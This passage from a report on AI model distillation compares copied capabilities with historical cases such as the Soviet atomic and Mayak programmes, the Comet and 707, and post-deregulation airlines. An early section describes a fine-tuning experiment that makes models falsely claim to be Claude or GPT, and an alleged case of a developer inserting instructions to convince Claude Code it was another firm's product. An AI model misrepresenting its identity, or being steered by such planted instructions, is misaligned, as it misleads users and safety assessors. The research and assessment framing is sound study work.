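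Even with complete records, it can be hard to decide whether one model was distilled from another. Lambert gives the example of a developer that uses GPT to produce some initial data and trains a small model on it to convert PDFs into clean text. The developer then uses the small model to produce much more data and trains a new model on that. Whether the new model is distilled from GPT is partly a matter of definition. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert expects the teacher to become harder to identify because open-weight models are now good enough to serve as teachers.

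### Models that call themselves Claude

A model's answer about its own identity is the most popular evidence of how it got its capability, but also the least reliable. Kimi K3 sometimes answers that it is Claude when asked in English, which many people take as a sign of careless copying, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 also sometimes claims to be DeepSeek when asked in Chinese.

An experiment published in 2026 shows how little it takes to produce such answers. The researchers collected several well-known models' answers to 1,000 everyday requests and removed any item that mentioned a model, a company or AI in general. They then fine-tuned other models on the rest (gave them a short extra round of training) and asked each one 22 questions about its identity, eight times per question. For comparison, they repeated the exercise with answers written by people.

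OLMo-3-32B, an open model from Ai2, identified itself as Claude in 2.8 per cent of cases after training on the human answers and in 52.8 per cent after training on Claude Sonnet 4's. Training on GPT-4o's answers raised the rate at which it identified itself as GPT from 45.5 to 70.5 per cent. Training on answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 or GPT-5.5 did little to make it identify itself as the model that wrote them.

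Style seems to be the main cause. Recent models have read a lot of chatbot text on the internet and have learned to associate Claude's style with its name. When the researchers rewrote Sonnet 4's answers in caveman English ("Brazil have Rio de Janeiro"), the effect almost disappeared in two of the three models tested. In the third, DeepSeek-V3.1, a little under half of the effect remained, so the content of the answers can matter too.

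A model's claim to be Claude is therefore consistent with large-scale distillation, with light training on a small public dataset, or with ordinary web text and no distillation. Before fine-tuning, OLMo-3-32B already called itself GPT in about a quarter of its answers and Claude in 4 per cent. A model that never mentions Claude may still have been distilled from it, because developers can train a false identity away. Fine-tuning had hardly any effect on the Nemotron models that Nvidia had already trained as assistants. The agencies also allege that MiniMax inserted instructions to convince Claude Code that it was a MiniMax product. If so, some of the answers MiniMax collected may already have contained MiniMax's name.

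A model can also claim another model's identity without taking on its behaviour. The researchers trained a large Qwen model, made by Alibaba, until it claimed to be Claude 40 per cent of the time, and then asked it 20 politically sensitive questions about China. Its answers still matched Qwen's positions. It called Taiwan an inalienable part of China in all five of its answers about the island, while the real Claude hedged every time. The researchers ran each set-up only once and call the work exploratory, but the result suggests that anyone assessing safety should be wary of how a model describes itself. One of the fine-tuned models introduced itself as Claude, "designed to be helpful, harmless, and honest", but it had picked up that description along with the name, and the description is no evidence that it would refuse anything.

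### What an assessor should record

Since one firm can originate some methods and copy others, a single label for the whole company will usually be wrong. An assessor should make a separate entry for each important capability, and another for the safety training, which may have come from somewhere else entirely. Each entry needs the suspected route, the evidence, who supplied it and when, and what the accused developer replied. For Kimi K3, the record might look like this:

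| Part of the model | Route | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Network design | Own research, at least in part | Outside researchers credit it with technical innovations, as Shen reports |
| Reasoning and coding | Mixed | NSA, CISA and FBI allege distillation from Claude Fable 5; a Moonshot employee disputes the timing |
| Safety training | Unknown | Not among the skills the agencies list for Moonshot |
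| Experience from originators' staff | Unknown | The founder's American doctorate is public, but it reveals little about later hires |

"Mixed" will probably be the most common entry, and it is more useful with proportions. Cursor, for example, said that a quarter of the computing for Composer 2 had gone into the base model. But a stage's share of the computing doesn't show how much it influenced the model. In the identity experiment, only 1,000 answers changed how a model described itself, a tiny amount of text compared with what it had already been trained on.

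Assessors should record the origin of a capability as "unknown" until somebody finds evidence. They should not change this to "copied" because the developer is Chinese or came late, or to "original" because it has published an impressive paper. Either guess would affect the rest of the assessment. If an assessor assumes that a firm copied its safety training, for example, they will see weak refusals as something lost in the copying, when the firm may have designed them itself and decided that they were good enough.

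## What copied weapons programmes show

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the United States, using an American design that its spies had obtained. Over the next decade its weapons plants contaminated a river, scattered radioactive waste across part of the Urals and killed several workers in unintended chain reactions. If copying brings capability without safety understanding, the Soviet programme is likely to show it, because the copying was secret and hurried and mistakes could be lethal. But American plants had fatal accidents too, and a government as indifferent to its workers as Stalin's might have harmed them just as badly without copying.

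### A stolen design and a copied bomber

Soviet physicists had their own bomb design, which was lighter than the stolen American one and was tested successfully in 1951. Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, explained decades later that they built the American version first because it had already worked and a failure would have been unacceptable. They also checked the stolen figures with their own calculations and experiments, so the designers understood the bomb well.

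Only a handful of senior scientists in the Soviet programme could read the reports its spies had collected, and plutonium plant operators were not among them. *Notes on Dark Sun*, about Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb, quotes the physicist Yakov Terletsky, who joined the secret police department for atomic espionage after the war. He found about 10,000 pages of reports in its safes, most of them American. A follower can have a great deal of written knowledge that never reaches the staff who need it.

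The Tu-4 bomber was a closer copy than anything the physicists made. In 1944 three American B-29s made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East. Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to reproduce the aircraft as exactly as possible, and the first Tu-4 flew in May 1947. An exact copy was impossible because American aluminium sheet was made in fractions of an inch and Soviet sheet in millimetres. Using the next thickness up for every part would have made the aircraft too heavy, and using the next one down would have made it too weak. Tupolev's engineers had to work out how much load a part carried before choosing its thickness, so they learned some of the reasons behind the design, which an AI developer's staff don't have to do when they distil a model.

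### What went wrong at Mayak

The worst harm came from producing plutonium for the bomb. Between 1949 and 1956 the Mayak complex in the Urals discharged radioactive waste into the Techa, a small river that villages downstream used for drinking water. On 29 September 1957 a waste tank at Mayak exploded after its cooling failed and the waste dried out and heated up. The fallout forced more than 10,000 people to leave their homes over the next two years. The Soviet government did not publicly admit the accident until 1989.

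The equivalent American plant, at Hanford in Washington State, stored its most concentrated waste in tanks from the beginning, which was much safer than pouring it into a river. Hanford still released large amounts of radioactive iodine into the air and contaminated the Columbia River, and many of its tanks later leaked.

Ignorance is a weak explanation for Mayak's contamination of the Techa River, because the plant's managers knew that radiation was dangerous and kept production going. The Smyth Report, the American government's account of its atomic bomb project, discussed the radiation hazards of making plutonium. It was published in August 1945 and came out in Russian the following year. Mayak set limits on its workers' radiation doses, but average doses exceeded them in the early years, and its doctors were soon treating radiation sickness.

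The plant's criticality accidents show more about missing knowledge. A criticality accident is an unintended chain reaction, which starts when too much uranium or plutonium comes together in too compact a shape. It seldom causes much of an explosion, but the burst of radiation can kill anyone nearby. Narrow vessels are safer than wide ones because they let more of the neutrons that sustain the reaction escape.

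*A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000) reconstructs the first criticality accident at Mayak, on 15 March 1953. Two operators were moving plutonium solution between vessels. Written rules limited how much plutonium each vessel could hold and required some vessels to stay empty, but according to the log, staff were already breaking both rules when the shift began. The people responsible for following the rules had never learned the reason for them, and neither operator had any training in criticality safety. When one vessel foamed and grew hot, they did not recognise a chain reaction. They moved the liquid back, carried on with the shift and told nobody. One of them fell ill two days later and eventually lost both legs.

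On 21 April 1957 a chain reaction killed an operator who was following the rules. Two months earlier the plant had stopped cleaning its vessels mechanically and begun rinsing them with acid, to save time and reduce staff contamination. Uranium built up as a crust in a vessel that was hard to see into. McLaughlin and colleagues consider the change of procedure a likely major contributor. Whoever made the change did not realise that mechanical cleaning had also prevented this buildup.

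Mayak then set up a small laboratory to measure safe sizes and amounts, which its engineers had been estimating by calculation because directly applicable measurements were not available in Russia. On 2 January 1958 the experimenters unbolted a large vessel and lifted it by hand instead of draining it slowly. Moving it changed the shape of the liquid, and their bodies reflected neutrons back into it. Three of them died within a week. McLaughlin and colleagues describe the team as knowledgeable, but say it did not realise how much a change of shape could matter.

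The stolen reports evidently had not filled this gap, or had not reached the people who needed them. The Americans may not have been far ahead, since the first edition of their *Nuclear Safety Guide* dates from 1957.

### Counting the accidents

McLaughlin and colleagues, a joint team of American and Russian specialists, describe 60 criticality accidents up to 1999. They separate accidents in processing plants, where a chain reaction should never happen, from those in research reactors and experiments, where staff deliberately work close to one. Adding up their entries by country gives these totals:

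| Country | Plant accidents | Deaths | Research accidents | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union and Russia | 13 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| United States | 7 | 2 | 26 | 5 |
| Other countries | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 |

The Soviet Union and Russia had almost twice as many plant accidents as the United States, but the United States had more than four times as many research accidents. Whether the follower looks more dangerous therefore depends on which type of accident is compared.

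Neither comparison gives an accident rate. Calculating one for the plants would require the number of batches each country processed, or the hours its staff spent within reach of the material, and calculating one for research would require the number of experiments. McLaughlin and colleagues describe the growth of production only in words. If Soviet plants handled twice as many batches as American ones, the two accident rates per batch were nearly equal, but if they handled half as many, the Soviet rate was almost four times as high. The numbers are also small enough for chance to matter. If the two countries had done the same amount of work at the same risk, 20 accidents would split at least as unevenly as 13 to 7 about a quarter of the time.

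The counts may also be incomplete. Mayak's managers learned of the 1953 accident only because an operator became ill, so a milder one could have gone unnoticed. American laboratories circulated accounts of even harmless bursts to discourage others from repeating the mistake. This openness probably explains some of the difference in the research totals.

The dates of the accidents are more suggestive than the totals. Mayak had its first plant accident about four years after it began separating plutonium. The United States had been doing the same work for more than 13 years before its first, in June 1958, and Mayak had already had three by then. The difference could mean that the originator knew something the follower did not, or that the Soviet programme accepted more risk. Before Mayak's first accident, nearly all its processing vessels had unsafe shapes, which McLaughlin and colleagues say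 was to maximise production.

### China after the Soviet advisers left

China's programme is a weaker example of copying. In 1957 the Soviet Union promised China a sample bomb and technical data, but in June 1959 it announced that it would not deliver the bomb, and in summer 1960 it withdrew its advisers. By then it had helped to plan and equip some of the factories and had trained Chinese specialists, but Chinese scientists had to do most of the weapon work themselves. They tested their first bomb on 16 October 1964. Several leading figures had studied in the West, including Deng Jiaxian, who had a doctorate from Purdue University. They therefore had much of the ability to understand and use outside knowledge that a pure copier might lack.

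If copying were the main source of danger, China's safety record after 1960 should be better than the Soviet one, but nobody can check this properly. McLaughlin and colleagues list no Chinese criticality accidents, but they worked from American, Russian, British and Japanese plant records, and Chinese plants may have had accidents that outsiders never heard about. Writers on China's nuclear safety usually have to rely on individual episodes, and two come up often.

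On 27 October 1966 China launched a missile with a live nuclear warhead across its own territory, and the warhead exploded at the Lop Nur test site in Xinjiang. The test is well established, because China announced it at the time and the United States detected the explosion. The precautions are less certain. Chinese accounts, largely from participants, describe earlier launches with dummy warheads and the evacuation of people near the flight path. If these accounts are accurate, the planners understood the danger and decided to accept it. The United States, the originator, had run a similar test in 1962, when one of its submarines fired a missile with a live warhead, but over the Pacific, where a failure would have threatened far fewer people.

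The evidence for the second episode is much thinner. A Chinese pilot, Yang Guoxiang, is said to have taken off on 30 December 1971 to drop a hydrogen bomb at Lop Nur, found that it would not release, and landed with it still attached. The story rests mainly on his own recollections, which appeared decades later. Foreign monitors recorded a Chinese nuclear test on 7 January 1972, which fits his account of a successful second attempt but does not confirm the first. The story is plausible, but too poorly documented to support an argument about China's safety culture.

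American aircraft have had worse accidents with nuclear bombs. In 1961 a B-52 broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, and in 1966 a collision over Spain scattered plutonium around the village of Palomares. The US Defense Department has acknowledged 32 accidents involving nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. China has published no comparable list, and the American total partly reflects how often the United States flew with bombs aboard, so it cannot show which country handled them more carefully.

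### What designers could not write down

Documents may not be enough even to make the weapon work. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that designers rely heavily on tacit knowledge. If all the designers retired without training successors, the bomb would in a limited sense be "uninvented", and making it again would partly mean reinventing it.

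Part of their evidence is that the originators badly misjudged the task. MacKenzie recounts in *Knowing Machines* that the first plan for the Los Alamos laboratory had room for 18 scientists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Some of the growth came from a decision to purify plutonium on the site, but jobs that the physicists had expected to be simple also needed a great deal of engineering.

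In the late 1980s, weapons designers had computer programs of up to a million lines but still could not fully explain how their weapons worked. They told MacKenzie and Spinardi that these programs left out major pieces of physics. Sometimes a program gave the right answer and the designers did not know why. They considered a prediction of a bomb's power "pretty good" if it was within 25 per cent of the measured result, and would not use a new program until it had reproduced the results of earlier tests.

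MacKenzie and Spinardi have good evidence that the originators did not fully understand why their designs worked. This may not have held followers back for long, since the first Soviet, British, French and Chinese tests all succeeded. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, asks how essential tacit knowledge is, and lists many other things a state needs, such as nuclear material, money and institutions that can run a large construction project. The Soviet scientists had to wait for Mayak's plutonium, so the four years between the American and Soviet tests are a poor measure of how long they took to acquire the design knowledge. Like the laser builders, they could also tell at once whether a design worked, in their case from a test explosion.

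### How the United States had to relearn Fogbank

The United States later had to do some of the reinventing that MacKenzie and Spinardi described. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, planned to resume making Fogbank, a classified material needed to refurbish the W76 submarine warhead. The factory that had made it in the 1980s no longer existed. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit for Congress, found that the agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the experienced staff had retired or left. Even so, the agency dropped the idea of an easier substitute, partly because it was confident it could make Fogbank again.

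In March 2007 staff discovered problems with the final batches of Fogbank. A Los Alamos journal explained the cause two years later, according to The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*. Staff had reconstructed the process from historical records, but the new Fogbank was purer than the old. One of the old impurities was essential, so they had to change the process to put it back.

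The original makers probably never knew that the impurity mattered, though they left few records and some of them may have known without writing it down. If they didn't know, they had spent years making a working material without understanding why it worked. A copier could have made usable Fogbank by reproducing every detail of their process, including the impurity, but would have failed by sensibly using purer ingredients.

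The popular claim that the United States forgot how to make its own warheads is exaggerated. In the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency denied having lost the knowledge but conceded that the departure of experienced staff had complicated the work. The agency had an obvious interest in saying so, but GAO also blames management. The new factory started about a year late, and the warhead was delayed by almost exactly as long. The agency had also stopped funding a pilot plant where staff could have practised. Of the $69 million in extra costs, only $22 million went on solving the production problems. The rest paid for developing a substitute and keeping an assembly plant ready.

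Some safety experience had also disappeared. The factory was the first new manufacturing facility at its site in 30 years, and the agency and its contractor disagreed about which safety guidelines applied and how to interpret them. The agency settled this late in the project by imposing stricter requirements, which caused further delay. An originator that stops doing something for long enough can end up in much the same position as a follower.

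### Later copies

Copying a weapon may have become harder since the Tu-4. Gilli and Gilli point out in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that Imperial Germany built a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*, whereas China has struggled to make fighters that rival American ones. They attribute the difference to an exponential increase in complexity, which means imitation no longer saves time or money. They also stress tacit knowledge, and in War on the Rocks they quote the former US defense secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors, who wrote that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen".

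One of their examples is the J-15, a Chinese carrier fighter derived from a Soviet-era prototype that China bought from Ukraine. Their 2019 piece in The Diplomat, *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology*, uses it to illustrate how serious China's engineering problems were, starting with the engine. They add that even a 0.1 per cent chance of engine failure would be unacceptable in a single-engine fighter. In April 2016 a J-15 pilot, Zhang Chao, died after his aircraft's flight controls failed. But new fighters are dangerous for originators too. The first prototype of the American F-14 crashed on its second flight.

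Not everyone accepts the broader argument, which Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues (2019) debate in *Correspondence*. It is also dated, since China now fits its own engines to its J-20 stealth fighters. It applies only partly to AI, because a model's weights, unlike a jet engine, can be copied perfectly. It applies better to safeguards outside the weights, such as account monitoring.

### Was copying to blame?

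Some of the people who died in criticality accidents were among the world's leading experts on them. In August 1945 a Los Alamos scientist accidentally dropped a heavy block onto an experiment with a plutonium core, setting off a chain reaction that killed him. Nine months later another scientist demonstrated a similar experiment with the same core, using a screwdriver to keep two parts of the apparatus apart. He knew exactly why they had to stay apart and how his colleague had died. The parts came together, and he died nine days later.

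Other accidents owe more to inexperience. In March 1964 United Nuclear opened a uranium recovery plant in Rhode Island, two decades after the United States began handling such material. That July an operator picked up the wrong bottle, although it was correctly labelled, and poured concentrated uranium solution into a wide vessel. Staff had started using the vessel only about a week earlier, for a cleaning job that the plant's licence did not cover. The operator died 49 hours later. The plant had been running for more than four months without a visit from the regulator. A new Soviet plant might have had the same accident, and observers could easily have blamed it on copying.

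Britain is a useful comparison because it also followed the United States in building nuclear weapons, but not under a ruler like Stalin. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, but in 1946 Congress cut off most of the exchange of nuclear information. In October 1957 a British reactor at Windscale caught fire while its operators were releasing energy that had built up in its graphite, a process they did not fully understand. This suggests that missing knowledge can endanger a follower even under a government that takes more care of its workers. But Britain was also rushing to make material for a hydrogen bomb, so this case does not isolate the effect of copying either.

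In the Soviet case the possible causes are even harder to separate. The programme was copying, but it was also racing to catch up after a devastating war, keeping secrets from its own staff and working under a secret police chief, Lavrenti Beria. The Techa releases seem to have resulted mostly from poor incentives, and the 1957 and 1958 criticality accidents more from a lack of knowledge. The Soviet record shows that a state can acquire a dangerous capability while the people running its plants do not understand the hazards, but not how often this happens or whether the plants would have been safer if Soviet scientists had invented everything themselves.

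The later record suggests that the missing knowledge was not especially hard to acquire. By 1968 the Soviet Union had replaced more than 95 per cent of its unsafely shaped vessels. Each country had about one plant accident a year around 1960, but only about one every ten years from the mid-1960s. Soviet staff achieved this without working alongside American specialists, whereas the laser builders needed contact with someone who had already succeeded. Neglect and poor feedback therefore explain more of the early accidents than a lack of tacit knowledge does. But the improvement took 15 years, and by then five workers had died in Soviet plant accidents.

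Later followers had published lessons to learn from. The first edition of the Los Alamos review came out in 1967. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Criticality Accidents in the Workplace* (2020), the most recent reported criticality accident anywhere was in 1999, at a fuel plant in Tokaimura, Japan. Workers there departed from the authorised procedure and used buckets to pour uranium solution into a wide tank. Two of them died from a danger that others had been describing in print for more than 30 years.

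## What later aircraft makers and new airlines show

An aircraft maker can usually get a detailed report on why a competitor's airliner crashed, whereas workers at Mayak had no way to read about American accidents. Regulators can also ground an airliner, so a maker that ignores the reports may be unable to sell it. For both reasons, aviation is where we should most expect followers to learn from other people's failures before repeating them.

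### How investigators explained the Comet

The British company de Havilland built the first jet airliner, the Comet, which began carrying passengers in May 1952. It cruised much higher than propeller airliners, in air too thin to breathe, so its cabin had to be kept at a far higher pressure than the air outside. On 10 January 1954 a Comet that had just left Rome broke up and fell into the sea near Elba, killing all 35 people on board.

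The airline, BOAC, stopped flying its Comets. A committee had little wreckage to study, so it recommended dozens of modifications to guard against every cause its members thought plausible, above all fire. Flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21 people, and the British government withdrew the model's permission to fly.

Engineers at the Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government research centre, suspected metal fatigue. Metal that can easily bear a load once may crack if it bears the same load thousands of times, and a Comet's cabin swelled slightly on every flight. The engineers put a complete fuselage in a tank, filled both with water, and repeatedly pumped extra water into the cabin and let it out to simulate flights. They used water because a cabin full of compressed air would have exploded and destroyed the evidence. This Comet had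 already made 1,221 pressurised flights. After another 1,836 simulated flights, in June 1954, the cabin split open at the corner of an opening in its side. Salvage crews then recovered a piece of the Elba aircraft's roof with a similar crack.

De Havilland had tested a section of the Comet's cabin for fatigue, and it had lasted about 18,000 cycles. But the company had earlier used the same section for a strength test, at up to twice the normal pressure. The strength test had stretched the metal at the weak points, which happened to make it resist fatigue better than the metal in any Comet in service. The fatigue test was sensible, but De Havilland did not know why the section had lasted so long.

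### What Boeing and Douglas did with the findings

A public inquiry heard the evidence that autumn and published its report in February 1955. De Havilland's competitors could read how the Comet had failed and why its maker's test had missed the problem.

Boeing's prototype for the 707 first flew in July 1954, about three weeks after the Comet split in the tank, so the findings cannot have shaped its basic design. But the 707 did not carry passengers until October 1958, and Douglas's DC-8 followed in 1959, so both companies had years to make changes. De Havilland had relied on the Comet's cabin not cracking during its working life. Boeing and Douglas designed their cabins so that a crack would run into a reinforcing strap and stop, which Boeing demonstrated by dropping blades into a pressurised fuselage.

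John Cunningham, de Havilland's chief test pilot, recalled people from Boeing and Douglas privately admitting that the same thing would have happened to them if it hadn't happened to de Havilland first. He was not a neutral witness, and Boeing already had long experience of pressurised aircraft.

The early records favour the followers. Of about twenty first-generation Comets in service, three broke up in the air within a year, two from fatigue and one in a thunderstorm. The 707 flew for more than two years before any passengers died in a crash on a regular service, near Brussels in February 1961. However, several crew members had already died on training flights, and more 707s crashed in 1962. No early 707 or DC-8 crashed because its cabin burst from fatigue. The inquiry had helped the followers avoid one cause of accidents, but they still had to discover others themselves. A Boeing study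 reported in Flight Safety Digest (1995) found that new aircraft types commonly had higher fatal-accident rates in their first years of service.

Boeing did not always apply the lesson to its own later designs. In 1977 a 707 freighter lost part of its tail to metal fatigue while approaching Lusaka, and all six people on board died. Boeing had stiffened the tail of that version with steel but had not tested the altered structure for fatigue.

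De Havilland strengthened the Comet and returned it to passenger service three weeks before the 707, but the 707 was much larger and took most of the market. Competitors therefore profited from knowledge that the originator had gained at its own expense. De Havilland might have published less if the inquiry had left the choice to the company.

### The Soviet jets

The Soviet Union's first jet airliner, the Tu-104, entered service in September 1956. Tupolev had developed it from one of his own bombers rather than copying the Comet. In 1958 two Tu-104s hit powerful updraughts and went out of control, killing 64 people in August and 80 in October. Tupolev's engineers then modified the tail, and the aircraft flew at lower altitudes. Soviet designers evidently learned from these accidents, but they did not publish a report, so engineers elsewhere could not learn from them.

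Accidents destroyed nearly a fifth of the 201 Tu-104s, a share similar to the 707's. Neither figure is an accident rate, and the Tu-104's rate can't be calculated reliably because there is no reliable count of its flights. Western journalists also suspected that the Soviet government kept quiet about crashes when it could.

The Soviet Tu-144 supersonic airliner, a more popular example of copying gone wrong, was not a direct copy of the British and French Concorde, although its engineers had help from espionage. Newspapers called it "Concordski" because the two aircraft looked so alike. Soviet agents obtained documents from Concorde's makers, and in 1965 French police arrested the head of the Soviet airline Aeroflot's Paris office for spying. A KGB archivist also alleged in his notes that a British engineer handed over some 90,000 pages in the 1970s. Those pages cannot have shaped the original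 design, because the Tu-144 first flew on 31 December 1968, two months before Concorde. The two aircraft also differed in their wings, engine layout and controls.

On 3 June 1973 a Tu-144 stalled during a violent manoeuvre at the Paris Air Show and broke up as the pilots tried to recover, killing all six crew and eight people on the ground. Investigators never settled the cause. One theory is that the pilots swerved to avoid a French jet that was photographing them, and another is that they were trying to outdo Concorde's display. Aeroflot began passenger flights with the Tu-144 in November 1977 but made only 55. In May 1978 a newer version caught fire on a test flight after a fuel leak and two flight engineers died in the crash landing, and passenger service ended within days.

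No one has traced either Tu-144 crash to a stolen idea that Soviet engineers failed to understand. Haste better explains the aircraft's wider problems, because the government, wanting to beat Concorde, put it into service before its development was complete. An original design built on the same schedule might have done no better.

### New airlines after deregulation

New airlines are a different kind of follower, because they buy aircraft with the maker's knowledge built in but have to learn to operate them. In 1978 the United States removed most of its economic controls on airlines, and many new airlines started up. They could fly the same types of aircraft and read the same accident reports as the established airlines, and they answered to the same safety regulator. Comparing the two groups therefore gives some idea of the danger of being new.

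How the safety of new airlines compares with that of established ones depends on what one counts. Barnett and Higgins (1989), in *Airline Safety*, estimated that a passenger's risk of dying on a flight was twelve times as high on the new jet airlines as on the large established ones. Rose (1991), in *Fear of Flying?*, compared this result with three other 1989 studies, by Oster and Zorn, Kanafani and Keeler, and Evans.

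| Study | Period | Measure | New airlines compared with established ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett and Higgins | 1979–86 | Risk of death per flight | 12 times as high |
| Oster and Zorn | 1979–85 | Fatal accidents per million departures | 0.90 against 0.22 |
| Kanafani and Keeler | 1982–85 | All accidents per million departures | No significant difference |
| Evans | 1971–87 | All accident rates, other things equal | About half as high |

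The studies conflict less than they seem to. Most accidents kill nobody, so a group of airlines can have an ordinary accident rate and an unusually high rate of fatal accidents. But only three of the 19 new airlines that Barnett and Higgins examined had any passenger deaths, in one accident each. One accident fewer would have cut the group's risk by about a third, to roughly eight times that of the established airlines. The twelvefold figure is good evidence that the new airlines as a group were more dangerous, but weak evidence about any particular one.

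The definition of "new" also matters. Rose points out that most studies group airlines that had flown charters or intrastate routes for years with complete beginners. World Airways, which had a fatal-accident rate of 51 per million departures in 1981–85, counted as a newcomer despite its experience as a charter operator.

Inexperience probably explains some of the difference. Oster and Zorn attributed 0.60 accidents per million departures to pilot error at the new airlines, compared with 0.16 at the largest established ones. Rose had earlier found that airlines with more operating experience had fewer fatal accidents. Evans thought closer attention from inspectors might explain the new airlines' low overall accident rate. If both explanations are right, a regulator can make up for some of a newcomer's inexperience but not all.

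### Do airlines learn from each other's accidents?

*Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) covers 1,346 accidents and less serious incidents at 310 American airlines from 1983 to 1997. It measures the industry's experience by the total miles all the airlines had flown. Among airlines with varied fleets, each doubling of that total was associated with about two fewer accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures, compared with an average of 2.8. Airlines with only one or a few types of aircraft showed no such decrease.

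The direction of this effect is more believable than its size. A stricter version of the analysis gives a drop of about five per doubling, which is more than the average rate itself. The measure also reflects everything else that changed as the miles accumulated, including better technology and new regulations. Haunschild and Sullivan suggest that airlines with varied fleets have better access to information about the industry and are more likely to have departments that analyse it. A small airline may receive the same reports but lack this absorptive capacity because nobody is free to study them.

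The more specialised airlines learned from their own accidents and incidents, particularly when these had varied causes. One airline executive described two seemingly unrelated accidents within a year. In one, a pilot took off without removing ice from the aircraft. In the other, mechanics forgot to replace covers on the engines, which lost their oil in flight. When managers considered the accidents together, they realised that pressure to depart on time had contributed to both. Another airline could tighten its rules on ice or engine covers after reading about either accident, but it would have to examine its own habits to find the same pressure there.

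Later studies also find that airlines learn from others. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) used data from 1990 to 2007, covering 64 American airlines according to Newswise. Airlines improved after their own accidents and other airlines' accidents. They also improved after near-misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after those without clear warning signs.

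Concorde had many warnings of this kind. Its tyres burst dozens of times before 2000, and several bursts punctured a fuel tank without killing anyone. In July 2000 a tyre burst on an Air France Concorde leaving Paris, fuel from a ruptured tank caught fire, and 113 people died. The makers then fitted linings to the tanks. They had built the aircraft themselves and knew about the earlier failures, so neither copying nor secrecy explains why the linings came so late.

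Closer contact may help airlines learn from each other's accidents. *Learning from Alliance Membership* (2021) examined 68 airlines and 231 accidents from 2008 to 2018 and found that an airline's accident rate tended to fall after accidents at its alliance partners. Partners meet regularly and share information about accidents, similar to the visits and telephone calls that the laser builders learned from. But the study did not check whether accident rates also fell after accidents at airlines outside the alliance, so it cannot show that partners learned anything from each other that they could not have learned from published reports.

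All of these findings need some caution. In *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, Bennett and Snyder (2017) created artificial data in which nobody learned anything and analysed it with the field's common methods. The methods still produced strong evidence of learning, partly because of how they add up past failures. Bennett and Snyder did not redo each earlier study, so some of the results may well hold. The Comet case is easier to trust because engineers could identify the exact defect and the changes that prevented it.

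### How the lessons reach followers

Under international rules, the country where an airliner crashes is responsible for the investigation and should publish a final report. The countries that registered, designed and built the aircraft can send their own experts. The purpose is to prevent another accident, not to determine legal liability. Many countries keep the investigators separate from the regulator, because the regulator's own mistakes may have contributed to the crash.

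Regulators can enforce the lessons of an accident report. Before an airliner can carry passengers, its maker must show a regulator that the design meets detailed requirements, a process called type certification. If a defect appears later, the regulator can order every operator to fix it. Airlines need their own certificates, which depend on their training, maintenance and management. A new maker or airline has to meet these requirements even if nobody on its staff knows which crash led to each of them.

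Airlines also share information about events that never became accidents, which AI developers do much less. *Sharing the Wealth* (Rosenkrans, 2013) describes an American programme in which the government and the industry look for hazards in shared data, and the programme's work with similar ones abroad.

The power to refuse an aircraft gives makers a financial reason to learn. After a DC-10 crashed in Chicago in 1979, killing 273 people, its maker, McDonnell Douglas, lost about 10 per cent of its stock-market value in four days. It lost another 10 per cent when the regulator grounded every DC-10 in the country. But Rose describes a study of 18 routes which found that passengers did not systematically avoid the aircraft afterwards. Rose thinks it is unclear whether investors worried more about the maker's reputation or the regulator's action. No regulator could ground an open-weight AI model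 in this way.

*No Firm Is an Island*, a study of large airlines around the world between 1981 and 2011, found that the strength and activity of the organisations monitoring an industry influenced how fast its members learned from failure. Rose gives a more concrete example of outside oversight. In 1978 the American regulator tightened its rules for small commuter airlines, and their passenger death rate fell by more than half between 1970–78 and 1979–85. However, the accident rate of the larger airlines fell by 54 per cent over the same period, so the new rules may explain only part of the commuter airlines' improvement.

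Certification also sometimes fails, even with an experienced maker. Boeing's 737 MAX passed certification with software that could force the nose down because of one faulty sensor. After a MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, Boeing and the American regulator told pilots how to respond but let the aircraft keep flying. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia the following March, and the two crashes killed 346 people. China grounded the MAX the next day, two days before the United States did.

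### Why China's airlines became safer

Decades of published reports had not made airlines equally safe. Barnett and Higgins found that the national airlines of communist and developing countries had eight times the death risk per flight of those from industrialised Western countries. The gap had barely changed in 25 years, and differences in routes did not explain it.

Chinese airlines later closed much of this gap. From 2000 to 2004 they had four fatal passenger crashes, one caused by arson, in very roughly ten million hours of flying, or about 0.4 per million hours. From 2005 to 2022 they had two in roughly 125 million hours, or less than 0.02 per million. Flying became safer in most countries over those years, but by far less.

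Chinese airlines had one of the world's worst safety records in the 1990s, when they could already read foreign accident reports, so access to reports can't explain why their record later improved. The airlines replaced Soviet-designed aircraft with new Boeings and Airbuses, and the makers helped train their staff. The regulator modelled many of its rules on American ones and required airlines to monitor flight data. It was also willing to hold back the industry's growth, and in 2007 it stopped accepting applications for new airlines until 2010. Crash numbers alone can't show how much each change contributed, and newer aircraft would probably have helped even under a weak regulator.

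Followers in aviation did best when someone had investigated earlier failures and published the causes, and when a regulator could ground unsafe aircraft or airlines. Boeing and Douglas had both advantages after the Comet crashes. China strengthened its regulator while continuing to benefit from the findings other countries published, but it has not always published its own. A China Eastern airliner crashed in March 2022, killing all 132 people on board. Three years later, the Chinese regulator had not published a final report, and it refused a request for more information on grounds of national security.

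## What generic medicines show

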